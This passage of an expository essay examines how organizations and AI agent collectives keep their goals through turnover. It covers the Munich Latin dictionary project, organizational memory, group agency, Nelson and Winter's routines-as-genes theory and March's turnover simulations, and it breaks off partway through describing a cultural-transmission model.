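# How Organizations and AI Collectives Keep Their Goals When Members Are Replaced: Routines, Memory and Culture

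## Goals, carriers and turnover: the basic concepts

Organizations often outlive their founders and keep pursuing the founders' goals. Some monasteries, courts and universities have done so for centuries, while replacing every member many times. Management researchers, economists and sociologists study parts of this as organizational memory and organizational learning, and philosophers have asked whether a group can want anything. Keeping goals through turnover is now also a problem for groups of AI agents (programs that use a language model to carry out tasks), because their operators can swap one model for another within hours and expect the work to continue.

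The Thesaurus linguae Latinae, a Latin dictionary compiled in Munich, is a good first case. In 1893 five German-speaking academies resolved to base it on all the Latin texts that survive from antiquity, down to about AD 600. They planned to finish in fifteen years, but by then the staff had only reached the letter D. Eduard Wölfflin, the Munich philologist who founded the project, died in 1908, and none of the people who worked beside him remain. Quinn's *Latin dictionary's journey*, a 2019 New York Times report, put the number of contributors up to then at nearly 400. About twenty people work on the dictionary today. It is roughly 80 percent finished, and the latest instalment, announced on the project's *News* page, runs from *reus* to *robustus*. NPR Illinois' *The Ultimate Latin Dictionary* (2016) gave 2050 as the likely completion date, and many of the staff told Quinn that they do not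 expect to live to see the dictionary finished.

So the people changed completely and the purpose hardly at all. What did the carrying?

Paper records can survive turnover without carrying the goal they were made for. The archive in Munich contains about 10 million slips, most of them quotations from ancient authors, sorted by word. According to the Thesaurus linguae Latinae's *Corpus of Evidence*, the project's description of its archive, the staff prepared the core of this material between 1894 and 1899 and have added to it ever since. To protect the archive, their successors moved the slips to a monastery during the Second World War and later put microfilm copies in a bunker under the Black Forest. But the quotations contain no instruction to write a dictionary, so someone could inherit all the slips and use them to write a history instead.

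Later staff inherited more than the slips. Wölfflin edited a journal from 1884 to 1908 in which hundreds of philologists tried out questions and methods, and the Thesaurus linguae Latinae's *History* traces much of the present practice to decisions from those years. The printed volumes gave newcomers a model to imitate, and editors revised their drafts. After 1945, with the work at a standstill, the academies set up an international committee to see the project through, and it still governs the project. German taxpayers supplied most of the money. The history shows that there were several carriers and that they held different things, but it cannot show which mattered most, because nobody has tested what happens when one is removed.

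### Goals and know-how

A *goal* is an outcome that a person or group works toward and uses to choose between actions. *Know-how* is the ability to get something done. People can write down some of their know-how as a *codified instruction*, a rule or method that a newcomer can follow. *Tacit knowledge* is the know-how they have not put into words and perhaps cannot. *Turnover* is the replacement of departing members by new ones. A *carrier* is anything that holds a goal or know-how and can pass it to later members. A carrier's *fidelity* is how closely later members' goals and actions match those of earlier members.

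One carrier, the *routine*, is a repeated, recognizable pattern of interdependent actions that several members carry out. In Munich, a contributor receives a word and its boxes of slips, checks every passage against modern editions, sorts the passages into groups and drafts an article. An editor then revises the draft, and the General Editor and outside specialists check it. This routine has outlasted the people in it, and some economists have likened routines to genes because they persist in this way. Another carrier, *culture*, is the set of assumptions, values and norms that members share and that newcomers learn mostly by watching and listening to colleagues.

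Goals and know-how can exist without each other. Suppose the academies had sold the whole operation in 1949 to a publisher of school dictionaries. The same editors would have gone on weighing the same manuscripts with the same skill, but the aim of recording every meaning of every word would have been lost. In the project's early years, the academies had the goal without the know-how. In 1893 they did not yet know how to reach it, and suitable methods came only with practice, which is one reason the fifteen-year estimate was so wrong. Then, at the start of the First World War, a significant part of the staff died in combat. The project lost whatever they knew and had not written down, but it kept its goal.

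The distinction between goals and know-how matters for reading the evidence, because know-how is much easier to measure. A researcher can count defects, hours per unit or wrong answers before and after people leave. To detect a goal, the researcher needs a situation in which pursuing the goal and repeating the old behaviour lead to different actions, and such situations are rarer. There is a small example in the Munich archive. The standard 1890 edition of the poet Silius Italicus had the word *nota* ("known") in one line, so the staff filed a slip under *notus*. A later editor, Josef Delz, decided that Silius had written *vota* ("prayers"), and the staff added a new slip under *votum* so that whoever writes that article will have the passage. Staff who cared only about processing the inherited boxes would not have added it. The staff seem to have been serving the founders' purpose, but they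 would have done the same if they were following a rule to update the slips without thinking about the purpose, and a single observation cannot distinguish the two explanations.

The goal also changed somewhat. Expectations rose over the decades, especially for Christian and late Latin texts, and the staff took on more work than the academies had budgeted for. This could count as fidelity or as drift, depending on how specifically the original aim is described. The project kept its aim of writing a complete dictionary of ancient Latin, but not its aim of doing so in fifteen years.

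### Where organizations retain information

*Organizational memory* is information from an organization's past that can bear on its present decisions, wherever it is stored. James Walsh and Gerardo Ungson defined it this way in a 1991 article that became the standard reference on the subject. More than 300 articles had cited it by 2010, when *What have scholars retrieved from Walsh and Ungson (1991)?* (Anderson and Sun, 2010) examined how later authors had used it. Walsh and Ungson named five places inside an organization where it retains information, and *How do organizations remember?* (Fiedler and Welpe, 2010) briefly explains each.

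Individuals come first, with their own memories of what has happened. One Munich editor had worked on *res*, "thing", on and off for a decade when Quinn visited, and presumably kept much of what she knew about it in her head. Culture covers how members think, feel and perceive problems. At the dictionary it includes the conviction that an insult on a wall in Pompeii is as good evidence of a word's meaning as a line of poetry. By "transformations" Walsh and Ungson meant the logic that guides how inputs become outputs, in other words procedures, such as the path from slip to printed article. Structure is the arrangement of roles, which at the dictionary are contributor, editor, General Editor and committee. "Ecology" is the physical workplace, which in Munich is two floors of a former palace, with a library of ancient texts and boxes stacked to the ceiling.

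The list has no natural place for the slips inside the boxes, though they are the core of the enterprise. In *Considering an Organization's Memory*, Ackerman and Halverson notice the same gap. They point out that Walsh and Ungson leave out an organization's internal archives, such as paper files and databases, and assume this was an oversight.

Ackerman and Halverson's own fieldwork shows how much this oversight leaves out. They spent eighteen months studying a telephone hotline that answered employees' questions about benefits at a Silicon Valley company. Agents had to begin forming an answer within 45 to 60 seconds. In one videotaped call, an employee complained that an eye-care provider had no record of her coverage. Before starting to solve the problem, the agent had used a call-tracking system, the employee phone list, a benefits database on a terminal behind her cubicle, the telephone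 system that had routed the call to her, and a piece of scrap paper for copying a number from one screen to another. Ackerman and Halverson conclude that the hotline had many small memories rather than a single one, and the agent's skill lay largely in knowing which to consult.

Most of those small memories held facts. The call-tracking records, for instance, let a different agent reconstruct the history of a caller's problem and continue working on it. But the same system also produced statistics that managers used to govern the group's later work. These statistics come closer to carrying a goal, because the numbers managers watch influence what later agents try to achieve, though that may not be a goal anyone had in mind when the hotline opened.

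Later researchers have mostly added to the list. The interviews for *Technology Is Not Enough*, an article in MIT Sloan Management Review, started from the five places and, according to the article's notes, also covered electronic information stores and the relationships through which people learn from their peers. Argote (2011), in *Organizational learning research*, starts from turnover and counts what one person learns as the organization's knowledge only if others could still access it after that person left. Argote's examples of where it might reside are tools, routines, social networks and members' knowledge of who knows what.

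Researchers have cited the scheme more often than they have tested it. Walsh and Ungson cited no quantitative study of organizational memory, and Fiedler and Welpe found few from the following two decades. Fiedler and Welpe surveyed 122 people at firms with several sites, mostly in consulting, finance, cars and electrical goods. Firms with more standardized procedures had better organizational memory, and codification (writing knowledge down and storing it where anyone can use it) statistically accounted for the whole link. This fits the Munich case fairly well, but a survey cannot show that codification caused the better memory. Fiedler and Welpe also studied only memory of information and did not ask whether the firms kept their goals.

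### Why a group agent needs a carrier

People often speak of groups as having goals of their own, as when they say that the academies want a dictionary. This may be shorthand for what some set of people want, but several philosophers think it is more than that. If they are right, a group can be an agent only if its goals persist.

Peter French argued in *Collective and Corporate Responsibility* (1984) that some collections of people are aggregates, like a crowd at a bus stop, whose identity changes whenever someone joins or leaves. Others, which French called conglomerates, keep their identity when their members change. They have internal organization and decision procedures, standards of conduct stricter than those that apply outside, and defined roles. A corporation also has what French called an internal decision structure, consisting of a chart of who answers to whom and rules for recognizing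 which decisions count as the corporation's. French held that when an act passes through that structure and fits established corporate policy, the corporation has acted for its own reasons, whatever the directors' private motives.

Christian List and Philip Pettit reach a similar conclusion by a different argument in *Group Agency* (2011). They are functionalists: they identify a belief or desire by its role in producing behaviour, not by what it consists of. On this view, an agent is anything that has representations of how things are, motivations about how they should be, and the capacity to act on both, and a group can be one. They use a voting puzzle to show that a group's attitudes may differ from its members'. Suppose a three-person committee is deciding whether the dictionary should start on the letter N. Everyone agrees that it should start if and only if there is enough money and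 enough trained staff.

| | Enough money? | Enough trained staff? | Start on N? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member A | yes | yes | yes |
| Member B | yes | no | no |
| Member C | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each member is consistent, but the majority accepts both conditions and rejects what follows from them. List and Pettit proved in 2002 that no procedure that gives all members equal weight and treats all propositions alike can turn every possible set of consistent individual judgments into a complete and consistent set of group judgments. A committee that wants to be coherent must therefore sometimes depart from its majority. For example, it could vote only on the two conditions and accept the conclusion that follows. It would then start on N although two of its three members think it should not.

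This may establish less than it first seems to. The committee's decision still depends on its members, since anyone who knew the voting procedure and how A, B and C judged the money and the staff could predict it exactly. Members can also manipulate the procedure. If B wants to leave N alone, B can deny that there is enough money. The first condition then fails by two votes to one, and B's private aim decides the matter. List grants part of this in *Group agency and social ontology*, which describes group agency as having "individualistic" foundations but argues that good social science often has to attribute intentional states to groups.

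That concession matters for the persistence of goals because, if there is no group mind apart from the members, a goal that outlasts them has to reside in something, such as a policy document, the habits of the remaining staff or the voting procedure. If B and C are replaced next year, whether the committee still pursues the dictionary depends on what their replacements receive and how they interpret it. French's corporate policy likewise survives a change of directors only if the new directors find it somewhere and treat it as binding. A reader who thinks that all talk of group agents is metaphor can still ask how such goals persist.

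### The parts of an AI agent

An AI agent also keeps its goals and know-how in several places, and the division between them is sharper than in an office. Its central part is a language model, a program that takes in text and produces more text. The model's *weights* are the numbers, usually many billions of them, that determine how it responds. Developers set them by training the model on large amounts of text and then on examples or ratings of good behaviour. This gives the model general abilities as well as dispositions, such as a tendency to be cautious or to please. Employees learn from their daily work, but a model's weights do not change in ordinary use.

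Everything specific to the job must therefore reach the model as text or be held in other software. The *system prompt* is the standing instructions that the model receives before its task. The *context* is all the text the model can take into account at a given moment: the system prompt, the request, any documents, and its own work so far. Context has a maximum length. If a long job is about to exceed it, the surrounding software may replace the working history with a shorter summary so that the agent can continue. This is called *context compaction*. A *memory store* is a set of records outside the model that agents write to and read in later sessions. *Tool code* is ordinary software that the agent can run, for example to search a database or send a payment. Tool code can also carry a purpose. If the payment program rejects any sum over a certain limit, that limit applies whichever model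 is in use.

Several agents that work together and share instructions, records or tools form an *AI collective*. Suppose such a collective drafted the dictionary's article on *non*, "not", for which the archive has nearly 50,000 slips. The system prompt would state the aim and the editorial rules. The agents would read the slips into their context in batches and record the categories they had settled on in the memory store. An agent that stopped halfway would leave its successor a *handoff*, a written account of the unfinished work. Turnover takes two forms here. A new session of the same model can take over, with identical weights but no access to the earlier session beyond what was saved. Operators can also make a *model replacement*, which switches the agent to a different language model but keeps its instructions, records and tools. Both carry a risk of *goal drift*, in which the agent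 gradually departs from its original objective.

For every carrier, human or artificial, we can ask what it holds, how people or machines copy it, and what the copying loses. The slips hold quotations, with notes on how to read them. For texts up to about AD 200, the first staff wrote out whole works and duplicated them mechanically, so that every word got its own slip. For most later texts, they relied on experts who read each work through and excerpted only what struck them as remarkable. The ordinary uses of ordinary words in late Latin are therefore mostly missing from the slips, and an editor today who wants them has to go back to the texts. A computer, by contrast, copies a system prompt perfectly, and any loss comes afterwards, when a different model reads the same words and acts on them differently.

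## The theory of routines as the genes of firms

The comparison between routines and genes comes from *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982), by the economists Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter. They were attacking the textbook view that a firm considers everything it could do and picks the most profitable option. Milton Friedman had defended that view in 1953 by arguing that competition, like natural selection, will make firms behave like profit maximizers whatever goes on inside them. Winter examined this argument in his doctoral dissertation, using simple models of an evolving industry. He recalled in *Pursuing the Evolutionary Agenda in Economics and Management Research* (2016) that Friedman's conclusion depended on several assumptions Friedman had not mentioned.

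Competition can favour a way of working only if firms stick to it. If every firm changed its methods at random each month, bankruptcy would remove firms without removing any method in particular. An evolutionary theory of firms therefore needs something that differs between firms and lasts within them, and Nelson and Winter proposed that routines fill this role.

They argue that each firm has its own narrow set of routines and, as a first approximation, will keep behaving as those routines have led it to behave so far. If the routines suit the market, the firm makes money and can expand by building a second plant that copies the first. Rivals notice the profits and try to imitate it. If the routines do not suit the market, revenue stops covering costs, and the firm has to shrink or find another way to operate. Successful routines therefore come to organize more and more of an industry's activity,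 even if no manager ever compared them with the alternatives. Genes play the same role in biology. They last from one generation to the next, vary, and become more or less common depending on how well the organisms carrying them do.

The theory's important claim for an organization that keeps losing members is that routines persist. Markets could hardly select a routine that vanished whenever somebody resigned. Nelson and Winter explained this persistence partly by what members know and partly by what they want.

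### Remembering by doing

On this account, an organization keeps most of its working knowledge by using it. In a factory where this week's orders look much like last week's, for example, each worker has a repertoire of tasks and knows what should trigger each one. The trigger is sometimes a supervisor's order, but more often it is a clock, a gauge, a hand signal to a crane operator, or a half-built car arriving on the line. One worker's finished task is the next worker's cue, so the factory can run without anyone understanding the whole process. No manual could describe that process completely, because much of what the workers know is tacit.

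Nelson and Winter grant that firms also keep files and that these matter, but files cost money to maintain, whereas ordinary work refreshes people's memories at no extra cost. However, an organization forgets what it does not do. A skill used only briefly every year or two gets rusty, and a drill is an expensive and inferior substitute for the real thing. Nelson and Winter were writing about skills, but the same reasoning applies to purposes. Suppose a newspaper's founders were determined to print true stories even when the owner objected. If no owner objects for twenty years, the whole staff may turn over without anyone having acted on that commitment, and nobody can be sure it survives.

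The effect of losing a member depends on what only that member knew. If the job is to run a standard machine, the firm can hire someone who already knows how. A supervisor who knows everything the leaver knew can teach the replacement. The firm has more difficulty when only the leaver knew something important, such as which of several competing requests to deal with first, or what to do when a particular machine starts to vibrate. The newcomer then has to work it out more or less from scratch, using clues the predecessor left and advice from colleagues in neighbouring jobs. That advice is not entirely reliable, because those colleagues may be using the vacancy to redefine the job in their own favour. The newcomer is therefore unlikely to reproduce the old performance closely, and the routine will, in Nelson and Winter's word, "mutate".

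Most mutations do harm, they argue, because the parts of a complex organization depend closely on each other, and a change that looks like an improvement to one member can cause trouble for another. Organizations that survive therefore tend to resist mutations. They look for malleable successors, and veterans talk recruits out of ambitious ideas. If the firm knows in advance that someone is leaving, it can have that person train a replacement. This works better when less of the knowledge is tacit, when the training period resembles the whole job, and when the person leaving wants the replacement to succeed.

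### Routine as truce

Members of an organization may know how to do their jobs but not be willing to do them. They want different things, and Nelson and Winter did not assume that members are devoted to the organization's smooth running. To address this problem of motivation, Nelson and Winter proposed that a routine is also a *truce*, a mostly unspoken settlement under which people with conflicting interests carry on without reopening the conflict.

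The settlement can differ a lot from the official rules. The working day may officially run from nine to five, while little gets done before 9:30 or after 4:45. Deadlines may slip by weeks, and people may decide what to do first by how angry the latest reminder sounds. Everyone expects this and allows for it, so a few people who suddenly began following the official rules might well disrupt everybody else. Supervision is also part of the truce. Some shop clerks would ignore customers if the manager never checked on them, but occasional checks limit the problem. Members are "content" only in the sense that they will keep performing to their usual standard, with the usual amount of grumbling.

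This explains how an organization can behave consistently even when its members don't share a goal. Suppose a publisher's sales staff want more titles, its editors want fewer and better ones, and its finance director wants only to reprint books that have already sold. They have ended up with thirty books a year, a number none of them wanted. It stays at thirty because the head of sales knows that pushing for forty would restart an argument about editorial budgets, and the editors know that asking for twenty would also start a dispute. An outsider who watched the firm publish thirty books a year for two decades might reasonably conclude that thirty was its goal.

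A truce can also be more rigid than a shared goal, which lets people drop a method that no longer serves it. People who share only a truce have to consider how others will interpret a change. Nelson and Winter point out that a sensible proposal may fail because colleagues would see it as a provocation, and that members rebuff even harmless initiatives to show that they are still defending their interests. The terms of the truce are rarely explicit and come from a tradition of past incidents and how each side responded to them.

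Newcomers were not there for those incidents and never agreed to anything, but they may still end up with the same truce if the conflict comes from the jobs rather than the people in them. If the publisher pays its head of sales a bonus for every title, each new head of sales will want more titles, will meet the same resistance, and may well settle near thirty again. But if the old number rested on a favour that one retired editor owed another, nothing maintains it once both have left. A newcomer may also breach the terms by accident, because nobody has ever said what they are. The veterans who could explain them are parties to the dispute, and Nelson and Winter expect their instruction to be coloured by their wish for a new truce "at least as favorable as the old one". They also doubt that a personnel department opening a second plant could find people who would settle into the same truce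 as at the first.

A truce therefore preserves behaviour fairly well as long as the balance of interests lasts, but it doesn't preserve goals, because it never included a common goal to pass on. If an organization keeps behaving the same way, even for a long time and through complete turnover, that is weak evidence that anyone inherited a purpose.

### Lessons without the history

Barbara Levitt and James March approached the same problem through the study of learning. Their paper *Organizational Learning* (1988) describes an organization as learning when its members draw conclusions from experience and encode them in routines that guide later behaviour. They use "routine" even more broadly than Nelson and Winter, to include rules, technologies, strategies, beliefs and cultures. These routines do not depend on the particular people who carry them out and can survive considerable turnover,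 passing on lessons to newcomers who did not experience the events behind them.

Routines save a great deal of time because people can follow a safety rule without repeating the accident that led to it. But someone who knows the rule but did not experience the accident cannot easily tell whether the rule still applies or whether the lesson was ever right. Levitt and March describe *superstitious learning*, in which people feel strongly that they have learned something but have misread the link between their actions and the results. In an organization that succeeds whatever it does, members credit their success to the routines they happen to be using, so more or less arbitrary early choices become fixed policy. A related problem is the *competency trap*, in which people become good at an inferior procedure by practising it and so never practise the superior one enough to make it worth using.

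Levitt and March are more specific than Nelson and Winter about when transmission to newcomers works. They cite a 1973 study by the sociologist John Van Maanen to report that most police recruits come to act and think in ways their colleagues recognize as proper police behaviour, even when this is very different from what drew them to the job. This is one of the few examples in this literature of an organization changing what its newcomers believe as well as what they do. Transmission tends to fail when many newcomers arrive at once, when the people teaching them lack time or standing, when newcomers also belong to a profession with its own norms, and when the organization is spread over great distances. A large intake is probably bad for a truce too, because the recruits deal mostly with each other rather than with colleagues who have settled expectations.

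Subgroups can also preserve a version of the past that the leadership has rejected. When the dominant group loses power, these "deviant memories" begin to affect what the organization does. An aim that seems to have disappeared may therefore return without anyone reinventing it.

### Replicators and their vehicles

*The Firm as an Interactor* (Hodgson and Knudsen, 2004) argues that if routines are like genes, the firm corresponds to the organism. It borrows its terms from the philosophy of biology. A *replicator* is something that gets copied, such as a gene. A *vehicle*, which the philosopher David Hull preferred to call an *interactor*, is the larger whole that carries replicators and interacts with its environment as a unit, so that its success or failure determines which replicators spread.

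They first tidy up the idea of a routine. A person's habit, they say, is an acquired disposition to behave in a certain way in certain circumstances, and the person still has it while not acting on it. A routine is the equivalent for an organized group: a capacity for a sequence of actions in which each member's behaviour cues the next. A firm that closes at the weekend still has its routines on Sunday. (Some field researchers draw the line differently, between people's general idea of a routine and its performance on a given day.)

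To decide what counts as an interactor, Hodgson and Knudsen write p(i, j) for the probability that i perishes if j does, and let ε be a small positive number. A whole w with a set R of component replicators must meet at least four conditions:

1. For every r in R, p(r, w) ≥ 1 − ε. The components almost always perish with the whole.
2. Every r is part of the structure of w and deals with the outside world through w.
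3. For every replicator or interactor x outside R, p(x, w) < ε and p(w, x) < ε. The whole and the outside thing can each survive the other's end.
4. The properties of w determine how many successors its components can expect in a given environment.

A firm usually meets the conditions. When it goes bankrupt, its routines end with it, but its employees keep their personal habits, so Hodgson and Knudsen do not count those habits as components of the firm. A team within the firm usually fails the third condition because it breaks up when the firm does.

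Under the third condition, a firm that would collapse if its founder died does not qualify as a vehicle, because individual people are interactors too. The firm must be able to survive the loss of any one member. But the condition applies to each member separately, so a firm could meet it and still become unrecognizable after losing all of them in turn.

Replacing a member also does not quite copy a routine. Hodgson and Knudsen adopt the anthropologist Robert Aunger's definition of replication, which requires one thing to give rise to two. A routine replicates in this sense when a firm opens a second plant. When a recruit takes over a job, the firm still has only one routine, and the recruit at best copies a set of habits. Replacing a member is more like a body replacing its cells, except that nearly every new cell receives the complete genome, while no recruit receives the complete routine,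 because no member had all of it.

### Testing the analogy

Hodgson and Knudsen concede that habits and routines are much less durable than genes and are copied much less accurately. A cell copies the DNA sequence itself, but someone picking up a colleague's habit sees only the behaviour and has to build a disposition that produces something similar. Two people can therefore have behaved identically in every observed situation and still act differently in one that is new to both. Pressure to conform corrects some copying errors, but only those that show in behaviour.

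Copying a whole operation is harder still. Nelson and Winter quote the scientist and philosopher Michael Polanyi, who watched a new machine for blowing light bulbs in Hungary fail for a year to produce one flawless bulb, while an identical machine worked in Germany. Their formal models assume that a firm can copy its routines perfectly, but they present this as a simplification and think close copying is difficult in practice. They give no error rate. Neither do Hodgson and Knudsen, who point out that it is an empirical question whether firms copy routines accurately enough for selection to work on them.

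Routines also differ from genes in that they can pass on acquired changes. A blacksmith's children do not inherit the muscles he builds at work, but his apprentice does learn his shortcuts. People copy routines by watching them in use, so they can also copy any changes that have crept in. Too many such changes would undermine selection, because a good routine would change before its results could have an effect. Hodgson and Knudsen cite the sociologists Michael Hannan and John Freeman, who think the danger is small because selection among organizations acts on deeply embedded and durable rules. Nelson (2005), in *Evolutionary Social Science and Universal Darwinism*, distinguishes a strict version of the analogy, which looks for close counterparts to biology's variables and mechanisms, from more flexible ones. Acquired changes count mainly against the strict version.

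They can even be an advantage, because staff can improve a routine on purpose, which no organism can do with its genes. But to improve a routine, staff have to know what it is for, and people who copy a routine by watching others tend not to learn that.

A gene that helps build the heart contains no aim of pumping blood. It stays in working order because animals with bad hearts die. A routine can likewise consist of steps without reasons, and competition will keep it in order as long as it is profitable. But the founders may have wanted something other than profit. Nelson and Winter limited their theory mainly to organizations that supply goods or services and have at least a vague standard of doing well or badly, and their chief example was the firm seeking profit. Such a firm's purpose is close to what competition preserves. The difference could be large for a charity, or for a dictionary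 funded with public money.

They also give an example of a skill that persists after conditions change. An American driving in England tries to avoid oncoming traffic by steering right, and so steers into it. The driver still wants to avoid a collision and would correct the mistake given a moment to think, but an organization in the same position may have nobody left who knows that this was the goal.

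A routine can carry a goal under Nelson and Winter's broad definition, which includes the rules of thumb that guide a firm's search for new methods, and even its corporate strategy. A yearly meeting at which editors ask whether the work still serves its purpose would be a routine of this kind. It would carry the goal only if the editors took the question seriously, and the minutes might not show whether they did.

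Levitt and March treat goals as targets, separate from routines. Members compare results with a target, keep the routines that seem to meet it and drop those that seem to fail. The targets also change, because people redefine the indicators of success and the level they hope for tends to follow past achievement, often as some kind of moving average. An organization can meet its targets every year while drifting far from its original aim, because each year's staff measure themselves against recent results. This drift can happen without turnover, but turnover probably makes it harder to notice, since fewer people remember the first target.

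### The case for starting from individuals

In *Organizational Routines*, Teppo Felin and Nicolai Foss (2004) think the theory starts in the wrong place. They collect definitions of a routine that range from "ways of doing things" to "grammars of action", and complain that writers include so much in the term (strategies, memories, incentives, truces) that it becomes nearly identical to the organization itself. A concept that broad is hard to measure, and it tempts writers to pick a successful company and credit its success to its routines after the fact. The criticism is fair to both books this section has drawn on for definitions. If routines include beliefs and cultures, as they do for Levitt and March, then the claim that routines preserve an organization's past through turnover is nearly true by definition.

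Felin and Foss's deeper objection is about explanation. As *methodological individualists*, they hold that explaining a collective fact means showing how it arises from the actions and interactions of individuals. They accept that routines exist but want to know where routines come from. Winter himself had said in 2003 that this question deserved "vastly more attention". Felin and Foss also object that Nelson and Winter used a metaphor to move from individual skills to organizational routines. The only evidence they found cited for that step was an experiment in which teams who had learned one version of a card game were slow to adapt to another.

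Felin and Foss also raise the problem of self-selection, which matters most for the survival of goals. Promising scientists have good reason to join the best laboratory, so an observer may credit the laboratory's routines with results that came from the people who chose it. The same could be true of goals. Someone willing to spend ten years on the Latin word for "thing" probably cared about Latin words before arriving in Munich. An organization might keep its goal for a century because each generation of recruits already shares it, with hardly any transmission within the organization. Its reputation and the universities that train its applicants would then carry the goal, and a study of its internal routines would miss both.

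Nelson and Winter anticipated part of the objection in 1982. They accepted that there is "substantial truth" in reducing an organization's knowledge to that of its members, since most of it is in their heads. But they thought the reduction left out how shared experience had linked those memories. For example, a worker's ability to signal "down a little more" is useless unless the crane operator can read the signal. An individualist can accept this fairly easily, because a link between two people is an interaction between individuals. The disagreement is narrower than the rhetoric on either side implies, and concerns whether a researcher may take routines as given or must first explain them.

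In a 2002 article that Felin and Foss quote, Nelson and Winter answered the demand for individual foundations. They said that economists who ask for such foundations usually want consistency with assumptions about rational choice, whereas they themselves wanted consistency with the evidence on how people and organizations learn. They cited brain research showing that skilled behaviour relies on distinct and durable memory processes. Felin and Foss accept that evidence for individuals but deny that it applies to organizations. In 2016, Winter described rational-choice theory as "overwhelmingly refuted" at the level of the individual, which would make it a poor foundation, and objected to economists' habit of ignoring evidence about what happens inside firms. He also said the remaining work concerns interactions between individuals, firms and markets, which gives individuals a larger role than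 the gene metaphor suggests.

Winter's defence works well against anyone who wants to rebuild routines out of perfectly rational agents. It is weaker against Felin and Foss, who can ask for an account of individuals without assuming that they are perfectly rational. But Felin and Foss are too quick to say that the 1982 book has no account of individuals. They write that it sidesteps motivation by postulating a truce, yet the truce is a fairly detailed claim about what individuals want, what they fear their colleagues will infer, and why they leave things alone. The book does not explain how a truce forms or provide a way to predict when it will break.

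Self-selection is harder to rule out using theory. A routine might survive complete turnover because newcomers learned it, because their positions pushed them into the same compromise, or because only people already inclined to behave that way applied. Observing an organization from outside will rarely separate these explanations. Researchers would need to study newcomers who had no say in which group they joined.

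## Formal models of organizations whose members are replaced

A computer simulation can separate the effects of selective hiring from those of training on the job, because the programmer can switch one off and leave the other running. The programmer also has to quantify things the theory of routines leaves vague, such as how often a newcomer adopts the organization's beliefs. In 1991, James March published a simulation of how an organization's beliefs about the world change as members come and go, and J. Richard Harrison and Glenn Carroll published one of how closely members share a culture.

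### March's model of mutual learning

*Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning* (March, 1991) models reality as *m* yes-or-no features, each set to 1 or −1 with equal probability. For a retailer, one feature might be whether customers will pay for next-day delivery. Each of the organization's *n* members has a belief about every feature, which is 1, −1, or 0 for no opinion. These beliefs are random at the start. The organization also has a *code*, March's name for the received beliefs in its procedures, norms, rules and forms. The code has one entry per feature, and every entry starts at 0. March used 30 features and 50 members, and ran each simulation 80 times.

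Two kinds of learning go on in every period:

1. Members learn from the code. Where the code has a 1 or −1 and a member believes something else, the member adopts the code's entry with probability p1. An entry of 0 has no effect.
2. The code learns from members who know more than it does. The program finds everyone whose beliefs match reality on more features than the code's entries do, and takes this superior group's majority view on each feature. If the majority disagrees with the code, *k* is the number in the group who disagree minus the number who agree. The code switches to the majority view with probability 1 − (1 − p2)^k.

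The formula works as if each of the *k* surplus dissenters had a separate chance, p2, of changing the code, and one success were enough.

Suppose the retailer's code is right about 15 of the 30 features, and eight members are right about more than 15. The code wrongly holds that customers will pay for next-day delivery. Six of the eight know they won't and two agree with the code, so *k* is 4. If p2 is 0.5, the code has a 1 − 0.5^4 = 94 percent chance of being right about delivery by the next period. If p2 is 0.1, the chance is only 34 percent. The six dissenters are also learning from the code during this period. If p1 is 0.9, each has a 90 percent chance of adopting its mistake, so if the code does not change this time, there will probably be no majority left to change it next time. If p1 is 0.1, five or six of them will probably still be right.

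Members in this model never observe reality and never learn directly from each other. Knowledge improves only because the code copies the better-informed members, including their false beliefs, and everyone else copies the code. The program identifies the better-informed members by comparing their beliefs with reality. A real firm would have to rely on sales figures or reputation, and March leaves out both.

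If nobody leaves, the members and the code converge on one set of beliefs and stay there, whether or not the beliefs are true. March found that the final code was most accurate when it learned fast from members who learned slowly. The code can learn only from members whose beliefs differ from its own. Slow learners take longer to correct their mistakes, but they also keep their correct beliefs for longer when the code is wrong, which gives the code more time to adopt them.

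### When turnover helps the code

March then gave each member a probability, p3, of leaving in each period and being replaced by a recruit with random beliefs. If p3 is 0.1, about five of the fifty members leave per period, and only about six of the original members remain after twenty periods.

The effect of turnover on the code depends on how fast members learn from it. When they learn slowly, turnover makes the code less accurate, because people leave before they have absorbed much and the organization makes too little use of what it already knows. When they learn fast, a moderate amount of turnover makes the code more accurate. Fast learners soon all agree with the code, so their beliefs can no longer correct it. Recruits know less on average than the people they replace, but occasionally one holds a correct belief that can fix an error in the code.

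Turnover always lowers members' average knowledge because long-serving members know more. March points out that each member therefore does best by keeping their own job while the organization replaces everyone else.

Turnover matters most when the world changes. March let each feature of the world flip with a probability of 0.02 per period, which changes about three features every five periods. Without turnover, the code grew more accurate for a while and then declined until it was no better than guessing, because all the members had come to agree with it. With a turnover rate (p3) of 0.1, it stayed moderately accurate to the end of the simulation, by which time the organization had replaced practically all its original members. March adds that this depends on recruits being random. An organization that hires people who already agree with its code loses much of the benefit.

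Later work supports March's main result but complicates the explanation. Rodan (2005), in *Exploration and Exploitation Revisited*, extended March's simulation and again found that low turnover helps and partly makes up for socialization that is too fast. Calantone, Zhao and Miller (2006), in *Adding interpersonal learning and tacit knowledge to March's exploration-exploitation model*, let members learn directly from each other and made some knowledge impossible to put into the code. Such knowledge can survive a member's departure only if someone else learned it from that member in person. They describe their results as both qualifying and extending March's.

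March's simulation immediately replaces each member who leaves, so it cannot show whether the benefit comes from the departure or the arrival. *Corporate Hierarchy and Organizational Learning* separates the two, using 24 years of company directories from the electronics firm Motorola to count arrivals and departures, and patents to measure how often its units combined ideas in new ways. Arrivals may have been critical too, but departures mattered more, apparently because they broke up habits. Departures of corporate staff mattered more than those of operating unit members. March had attributed the benefit to newcomers' diversity, which seems to have contributed less than departures at Motorola.

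There is also some doubt about exactly what March simulated. Chanda and Miller (2019), in *Replicating agent-based models*, rebuilt the model independently and found disparities between the published description and the program behind the results. The rules above follow the published description. Such problems may be common, because researchers rarely repeat each other's simulations. Hauke, Achter and Meyer (2020), in *Theory Development Via Replicated Simulations and the Added Value of Standards*, rebuilt a model of routines that 158 publications had cited and none had replicated. An ambiguous passage in the model's description allowed two versions of the program, and they had to run both to learn which one reproduced the original results.

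### Harrison and Carroll's model of cultural transmission

Harrison and Carroll's 1991 paper, *Keeping the Faith*, has no external reality. Each member has one score, for how fully he or she has absorbed the organization's culture, and the average score measures how well the culture has spread. Takahashi (2021), in *組織文化の組織内浸透に影響を与える要因* ("Factors influencing how organizational culture spreads within organizations"), describes the model and then rebuilds it. Three functions change the scores:

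- Hiring. The rates of entry, growth and turnover determine how many people join in each period. A selectivity parameter determines their scores: a more selective organization gets recruits with higher scores that vary less.
- Socialization. Management training and the influence of colleagues raise scores, and without reinforcement scores decay.
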